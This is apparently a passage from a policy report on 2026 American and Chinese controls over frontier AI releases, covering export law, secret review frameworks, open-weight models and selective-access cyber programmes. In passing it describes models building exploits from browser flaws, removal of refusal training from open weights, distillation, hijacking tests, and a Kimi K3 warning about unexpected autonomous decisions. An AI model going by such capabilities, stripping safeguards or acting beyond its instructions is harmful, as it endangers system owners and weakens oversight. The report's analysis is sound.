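In the same fortnight, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

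Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the normal way to release models. The company believes such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including partners abroad. According to teiss, Altman said he accepted extensive safety testing but not "the government picking the customers". He has a point, especially from a foreign customer's perspective. A company in Seoul can wait for a model to pass a test, but it can do little to get onto a private list when nobody has told it the criteria.

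On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it the next day, after the public had waited just under two weeks.

### The framework that the government has not published

The agencies finished the executive order's framework almost exactly on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to discuss it the following day. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and who may read it.

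Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The secrecy probably favours the largest developers, because a company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them. Customers abroad are even worse off, because they can't tell whether the next model they depend on will arrive on schedule.

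### Whether export law covers the use of a model

The letter of 12 June depends on three claims: a frontier model is controlled technology, using it remotely is an export, and a rule about military intelligence in certain countries can support a worldwide requirement. Lutnick cited two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

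The claim that a model is controlled technology is at least plausible. Export law covers intangible technology, which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain other things. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But no rule in force listed model weights as a controlled item, because the administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, adds that even the Diffusion Rule covered only the weights, whereas Lutnick's letter covers the models themselves. Lutnick also did not identify the controlled items that the models help people develop, produce or use.

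BIS could probably fix much of this defect. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that cause concern and publish a control in a holding category of the export list, so that every developer would know whether the control applied to it. The procedure is also in doubt. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one.

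The claim about remote use is much weaker, because a user with hosted access never receives the weights. In older opinions, BIS treated such use as not an export, and the Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if export law already covered it. For a foreigner inside the United States, the department has to rely on the concept of a "deemed export", in which releasing technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access alone is not enough.

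The government's best reply is that a developer could copy a model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review makes a good counterargument from the rules for ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though an engineer could, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. And because distillation takes so many questions, it might justify limits on suspicious accounts, but it hardly justifies treating a single question from a Canadian lawyer as an export.

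The controlled technology could instead be the model's answers rather than the model itself. A user clearly receives those answers, and working attack code might well count as information necessary to use a cyber weapon. As Just Security points out, a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's outputs without getting the weights. But Lutnick's letter names the models and does not mention any class of output. A control on dangerous answers would fit the reported danger better, and would let everyone keep using the model for tasks such as summarising contracts.

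The worldwide scope is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accept that the models' offensive capabilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but call a requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. A defender of the letter could answer that a company unable to check nationality can't tell an ordinary British user from a Russian intelligence officer with a British address. That seems a serious argument for restricting a model like Mythos 5, but it would apply equally to any other model with similar capabilities, and according to Rozenshtein the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those.

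Rozenshtein found the authority "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The claim about remote use matters most because, if a court rejected it, the other two claims would still support controls on people who handle the weights, but not on ordinary users.

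On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the directive in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its complaint also invokes a legal protection for "informational materials". The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction.

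Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which removed most of what Legion was suing over. Courts usually decline to rule on a withdrawn order unless the government is likely to repeat it, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. There is no reported ruling on the merits. Another case may not come soon, because the developers, who have the most at stake, seem to prefer negotiation. Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, and HSF Kramer advise other companies that cooperation may get them a faster and better result than litigation.

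### A foreign employee in California and a British bank

If model weights are controlled technology, Anthropic needs a licence to give a Canadian engineer at its San Francisco office access to them, because that access is a deemed export to Canada. The law is clearest in this case, but the policy may also make the least sense here, since Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A Canadian with a green card would be unaffected, because the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals.

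If the same engineer worked at a San Diego software company that uses Fable 5 to check code, they would have no access to the weights, so the licence requirement would hold only if typing a question "releases" the model. The letter of 12 June applied equally to both jobs. The exemption of 26 June let the engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. It covered the San Diego job only if the employer was on the list.

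A British bank with hosted access is in a weaker position than either. Lutnick's letter treated it as foreign because it is incorporated abroad, presumably even when an American employee was using the model. The case for a licence depends on all three claims, and the military-intelligence rule does not target Britain, so the department would have to argue that the model might pass from the bank to somebody else. The bank lost Fable 5 on 12 June and regained it on 1 July at the earliest, or later if it bought access through a cloud company. It could not have applied for a licence itself, because Lutnick had told Anthropic to apply. A New York subsidiary on the approved list, including its British employees, could have used Mythos 5 from 26 June.

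The bank needs no such licence today, but its legal position is the same as on 11 June, when it didn't need one either.

### Whether the framework is a licensing system

A licensing system forbids an activity unless an authority permits it. A well-designed one also has a clear legal basis, published criteria, a body responsible for decisions and a way to appeal. These features protect applicants from arbitrary decisions. A system that lacks them may be badly designed, but it is still a licensing system.

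| Mark of a licensing system | The executive order's framework | The letters to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permission required | No, on the order's own terms | Yes, before serving any foreign national |
| Legal basis | A presidential order, with no new statute | Export law, on a contested reading |
| Published criteria | None; the tests are classified and the framework is secret | None |
| Deciding body | The NSA director designates covered models, but nobody has formal power to approve a release | The Commerce Secretary |
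| Appeal | The order creates no rights that a court can enforce | A lawsuit like Legion's |

On paper, the framework does not require government permission. The administration has consistently called it voluntary, and the order's disclaimer supports that. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but also that he did not believe more regulation "equates to more national security".

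Critics reply that the government can punish a developer who declines. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The Center is a liberal think tank with little sympathy for the president, but the free-market R Street Institute has similar worries. It asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies that it can use whenever somebody finds a vulnerability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded within days of the shutdown that developers need the government's permission to release a frontier model.

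Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Kessler, who heads the enforcing agency. When a member of the House committee asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's pathway. That answer makes it difficult to call the process entirely voluntary. OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence, because a company that sells to the government and expects to need its goodwill might have agreed to a two-week delay anyway.

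The critics sometimes overstate their case. An is-informed letter restricts exports and can't forbid a developer to serve American citizens. The June letter cut them off only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Two episodes in one month also don't establish that every developer has to wait for approval. It is probably fairest to say that American developers can release a model at home without permission, but can't count on keeping their foreign customers if they ignore a government request. For users abroad, this differs little from licensing in practice.

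Early review can still be useful. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If defenders get such a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair the most important flaws before attackers find them. A government may also hold classified intelligence that helps it judge the danger. The developers largely accept the case for early review. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the tests to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity, whereas the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities.

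CEPA adds that a voluntary framework may need some coercive power behind it, since otherwise the least careful developer can stay out. This seems right. But the government banned Fable 5 three days after release, even though the model had already been through government review. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Such a review improves security only if developers and defenders can rely on the result, so they need to know what the government is testing for and who can overrule the testers.

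### Sharing models with foreign governments

People outside the process cannot be sure whether the framework allows developers to share a covered model with a foreign government before release. The executive order does not mention foreign governments. Its clauses on trusted partners do not exclude them, but the stated purpose of those clauses is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The answer may be in the unpublished text, so Conner listed the question as still open in October.

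Before the framework existed, developers shared models with allied governments ahead of release. Anthropic says it worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the American government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If the framework treats the British institute as an ordinary trusted partner, the institute would get a covered model only if American officials agreed, and only after the American government had had access for up to 30 days. If the framework rules out sharing altogether, allied governments would have to judge a new model after its release, when their own banks and hospitals may already be using it.

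A new licence requirement would make it harder for foreign safety institutes to examine American models. The letter of 12 June had no exception for these institutes, so, read strictly, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence before British officials could investigate the reported bypass. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

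### The September accord and the bills in Congress

Since August the administration has put more weight on self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

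The accord lets signatories release models without waiting for government approval, but it does not guarantee access. Its auditors report to the company's board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Commerce Department can still send is-informed letters.

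Congress or a court would have to settle how far that power extends. The Center for American Progress wants a statute that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but neither of these two is among them.

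## Open weights and China's draft export controls

The Commerce Department was able to cut off Fable 5 in June because Anthropic's customers had only hosted access. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model's weights to its own machines can't lose the model that way. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that wants this protection usually has to use a Chinese company's model. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would cover some of those models.

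### What a downloaded model leaves out

The US government has relied on this independence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It never used Z.ai's service, so Z.ai couldn't refuse it access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a provider can't change or retire a model that its users hold. For example, a hospital that has spent six months checking a model's summaries can keep using that same model for ten years.

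The download contains only the model as it was at release. If the developer later fixes a fault, the user has to find and install the new version, and the developer may decide to keep that version closed. An organisation has to find computers and staff, and also build any monitoring and filters it wants, because the developer's own remain on the developer's servers. These safeguards can matter even for honest users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot AI warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

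Having a model's weights does not always mean having legal permission to use them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a company has to read the terms before building a product on it. A July article in the National Law Review warns that a business subject to American export rules can risk violating them by the way it works with a Chinese model.

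### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only the model's ability to attack computer systems.

The institutes first used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. They gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. A model gets partial credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.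 The strongest closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

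The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so one success in ten does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. For a criminal, however, the practical gap between the models may be smaller than the gap in their scores, because the institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

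Evaluators often measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. CAISI does this with a measure that combines many tests, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of its results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar estimates. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a fixed version of a popular index to compare models from different years, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

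| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | Overall capability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, January to May 2026 | Average of the leading open models | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
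| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, reported by HeadTopics | General index, late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary widely between them. On school competition mathematics, it beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview or came within about two points of it. On a public collection of real software faults, it scored 75 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 90. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 80. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

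Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can leak into its training data. The essay *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. It also warns that evaluators who run an open model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The most flattering comparisons still deserve some suspicion. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the two institutes found it far behind at building attacks.

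The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing rented chips and American developers have got better at blocking distillation. It cites the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. But the index changed its method shortly beforehand and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The American rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain the scores of models already out by then. Nine months is a reasonable forecast, but a December estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* still puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind.

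### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

Developers worldwide build on Chinese open-weight models, but nobody has a good count of the users. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many developers' models. It also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and were the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

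Each figure measures something narrower than worldwide use. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around between models, and its statistics exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one engineer can download it a hundred times and a single download can serve a million people. Chinese developers look much smaller when measured by revenue. According to an estimate by 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, but this understates their reach because users of a free model may pay its developer nothing.

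The work people do with these models may be more informative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anybody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Chinese models are popular even in the United States because, according to 80,000 Hours, anyone can download and build on them for free.

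National AI projects also build on Chinese open-weight models. The National Law Review reports that developers in the United Arab Emirates built the K2 Think model on Qwen, and that Singapore's SEA-LION project moved to a Qwen base, though American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. South Korea has been stricter about independence. It reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme for relying on components that others had trained.

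### What Announcement No. 48 requires now

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It imposes a registration requirement that already applies. It also proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. Registration covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and passing ownership or control to a foreign person or company. The ministry can add other situations. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the main details a company must supply, such as the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

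The company decides for itself whether the duty applies. A later article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that registration is a filing and does not require the ministry's approval. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license. It also connects the rule on changes of control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese regulators had the deal reversed.

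The public could comment on the catalogue until 15 November. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the additions as proposals and the interim registration duty as in force. The ministries had therefore not finalised the catalogue by then, so the licensing rules below are a draft.

### Which models the draft would restrict

A licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

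- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "globally leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, the source code, the design, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

The compute test currently covers no Chinese models. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Parameter count matters more because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their network for each request. Such a model can have many parameters but take much less computing power to train than a model of the same size that uses its whole network. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models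 with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under the size threshold, but a good model would probably still meet the top-ten test. The draft doesn't name a ranking organisation, and the ranking can concern overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. A model could easily rank ninth on one list and fifteenth on another, and the draft doesn't say which list would count.

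The rules on training data would apply to models of any size. If a company offers a model as a service, it could not export the model if it was trained on "core data", and would need a licence if it was trained on "important data". These are the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law. The rules would apply even if the company exported only the weights and kept the training data in China.

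Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, describes two exceptions for important data. One applies if anyone can lawfully get the data from public sources. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data the developer used, and the developer also takes safety measures, keeps the important data out of the model's answers, and doesn't substantially advance the core technology of the field concerned. Neither exempts a model that meets one of the size or ranking tests, because those tests fall under a separate entry.

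The Ministry of Commerce presents the additions as a safety measure that targets no particular country. In answers reported in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it warns that some of this technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained it. That explains the proposed ban on exporting systems that write and disguise malicious code, but explains much less well why a company should need a licence to export a harmless translation model with 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, and notes that the catalogue's recent additions have mostly covered industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and battery materials. A professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and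 PV for export controls* (2026) also talks about preventing others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

### One model and four ways to offer it abroad

Suppose a Beijing company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters without using any core or important data. The draft would still restrict the model because it is over the parameter threshold.

| What the company does | Proposed treatment | Registration duty today |
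|---|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model on servers in China | No export licence | Apparently none |
| Licenses the weights to a German manufacturer | Export licence | Yes |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence for the first release | Unclear |
| Runs the model on its own cloud in Singapore | Export licence, which may be automatic | Unclear; probably yes if it licenses the model to a Singapore subsidiary |

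The Ministry of Commerce's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who types questions into an app receives only answers, so the ministry would not restrict hosted access. American officials took much the same view of cloud software until the letter of 12 June, which also covered hosted access. A British bank could use the restricted Chinese model through hosted access without Beijing's permission, but it would have to send its questions to China, which many banks and hospitals would refuse to do.

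Such customers would prefer to run the model themselves. The developer could supply the German manufacturer with a copy, but it would need an export licence even if it kept all its intellectual property. Smaller versions that run on phones and personal computers would be exempt, but the ministry has not defined how small they have to be.

If the company published the weights, it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says involves almost no wait between filing and export. The National Law Review points out that a first release would still need that licence, because the exclusion for public technology covers only what is already public. After the release, the German manufacturer could download the weights. The company's unpublished training methods would stay under control. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to rush to release their largest models before the catalogue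 takes effect.

Under the draft rules, a Chinese developer that runs its model on a cloud in Singapore is exporting it, even though the developer still operates the model itself and customers receive only answers. The developer can get an automatic licence if the ministry considers the risk controllable, for example when the model runs on the developer's own cloud. It is less clear what would happen if the developer rented the machines from another company. The developer would also need an American licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips for its own data centre. The service could then depend on approval from both China and the United States.

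If the company had trained the model on core data, it could neither license nor publish the weights. The ministry mentioned only restricted models in its assurance about hosted access, so it is uncertain whether foreigners could use a prohibited model through servers in China.

The draft is clearly milder towards ordinary foreign users than the June letter was, and China published it for comment. But automatic licences are still only a promise, because officials have yet to write the procedure or say who qualifies. They could also later delay open releases without changing the thresholds. Officials also promise extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, so a country's diplomatic choices might affect which Chinese technology it can get.

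### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release value the protection it gives against a foreign government's orders, and also users' freedom to adapt the model to their own language or profession, keep their data at home, and run it wherever is cheapest. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings, and AISI says it needs this access for some of its own safety work. Prices also differ considerably. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

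Low prices help defenders who have to check a lot of software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security planted vulnerabilities in specially built web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent, more than any closed model in the test, at 81 cents per confirmed finding. The cheapest closed model cost $9.54 per confirmed finding. The company used its own system and did not test any of Anthropic's models, but the results suggest that a hospital in a poorer country could get useful security work out of a model it can download.

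Attackers benefit from open weights as well. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Z.ai can't withdraw copies that people already have, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. If a developer discovers that a model it has published is dangerous, it can only advise people not to use it, whereas the developer of a closed model can block an account or repair a safeguard.

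The harm a release adds depends on what attackers could already do and how well defenders have prepared. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is a good argument for delaying the release of the most dangerous models. It applies less well to a water company in a dependent state that can't get those closed models, because its defenders and attackers may receive the new capability on the same day. Such a company needs either earlier access to the closed models or more time before the open release.

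The case for releasing Kimi K3 seems stronger than the case against. The model is useful for much ordinary work, and it never took full control of its target in the 41 browser tests. That may not be true of the next generation. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos within months. If its developer published the weights, people everywhere would have a capable tool for both attack and defence, and nobody could reverse the release. China's draft export controls would give officials a chance to stop it if they were willing to withhold the automatic licence.

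Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A company that adapts its software to one family of Chinese models can also find it expensive to switch. But Beijing has less power over a downloaded model than Washington has over a hosted one, because Beijing can block new versions but cannot withdraw copies that companies already have.

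CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested, but easier to hijack than the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested whether outsiders could misuse the model or take it over, so its results can't rule out a weakness the developer put there deliberately. A sensible user would limit the model's access to their network, as they should with an American model too.

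Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August that open-weight models are a more capable and more politically exposed hedge than people commonly assume. China's announcement two months later supports their point about political exposure. A country could reduce that exposure by using open models from elsewhere, and those options have recently improved. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and is promoting it as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

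Ergo does not yet match the best Chinese models. HeadTopics reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on Raschka's index in early December. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Ergo would still be good enough for many offices, and a copy of it is as hard to recall as a copy of Kimi. Future versions are less certain to be open, because a company that gives away its best model must find another way to pay for the next one.

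## Access for selected partners and allies

Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developers of those closed models give this capability only to chosen organisations or states, on stated conditions, a practice known as selective access.

Ordinary commercial access is open to anyone in a supported country who pays and follows the developer's usage policy. A right of access would be much stronger, because somebody would have a duty to supply the model and a rejected user could go to a court or regulator. Members of a selective scheme get a better tool than ordinary customers, but they usually have no more legal protection if they lose access. Economists would call a model shared this way a club good, because members can use it without depleting it and outsiders can be excluded.

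In April 2026, almost no hospital in the world had a place in any partner programme. One without a place might be a hospital in Montevideo, Uruguay, with two people in charge of computer security and a patient-records system that a local firm wrote fifteen years ago.

### Country lists, ownership rules and identity checks

A hospital in Uruguay can buy Claude only if the country is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make this a condition of use and describe the list as the places Anthropic "currently supports", which does not guarantee future access.

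Since September 2025 Anthropic has restricted access by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. A hospital in Montevideo would lose access to Claude if a Chinese company bought 60 per cent of it, even if its doctors, patients and records all stayed in Uruguay. Anthropic said that companies had been getting round its country restrictions through subsidiaries elsewhere, and that such customers might use distillation to advance their own AI.

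OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Mugglehead's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-owned firms from AI services over security concerns* reports that Google's Gemini is also officially unavailable there, and that users often get round the restrictions on American chatbots. Identity checks are partly a response to this. OpenAI's *API organization verification* requires a government-issued document, and OpenAI can still reject an applicant with valid documents if the applicant's organisation does not meet the current eligibility requirements.

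Anthropic's ownership rule is stricter than American law, which, apart from sanctions, does not currently forbid a developer to serve a Chinese-owned hospital. If such a hospital lost its account under the rule, it would not regain access even if the United States lifted all its export controls.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Foreign diplomats complained to Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, that only American participants could join at first. Kerry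 writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that their frustration predated the June ban.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, for a total of around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose organisations for which a software breach would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people each. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries besides India. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO are also members.

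OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by early September, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry among the users. Daybreak has therefore reached several European governments that were still waiting for Mythos in July.

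In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals and opened the combined program to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and OpenAI has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Anthropic, usually within days |
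| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Simulated attacks that the target has authorised | Anthropic, in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Anthropic together with the US government, with no set time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Everyday defensive work | OpenAI |
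| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing with specialised cyber models | OpenAI, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

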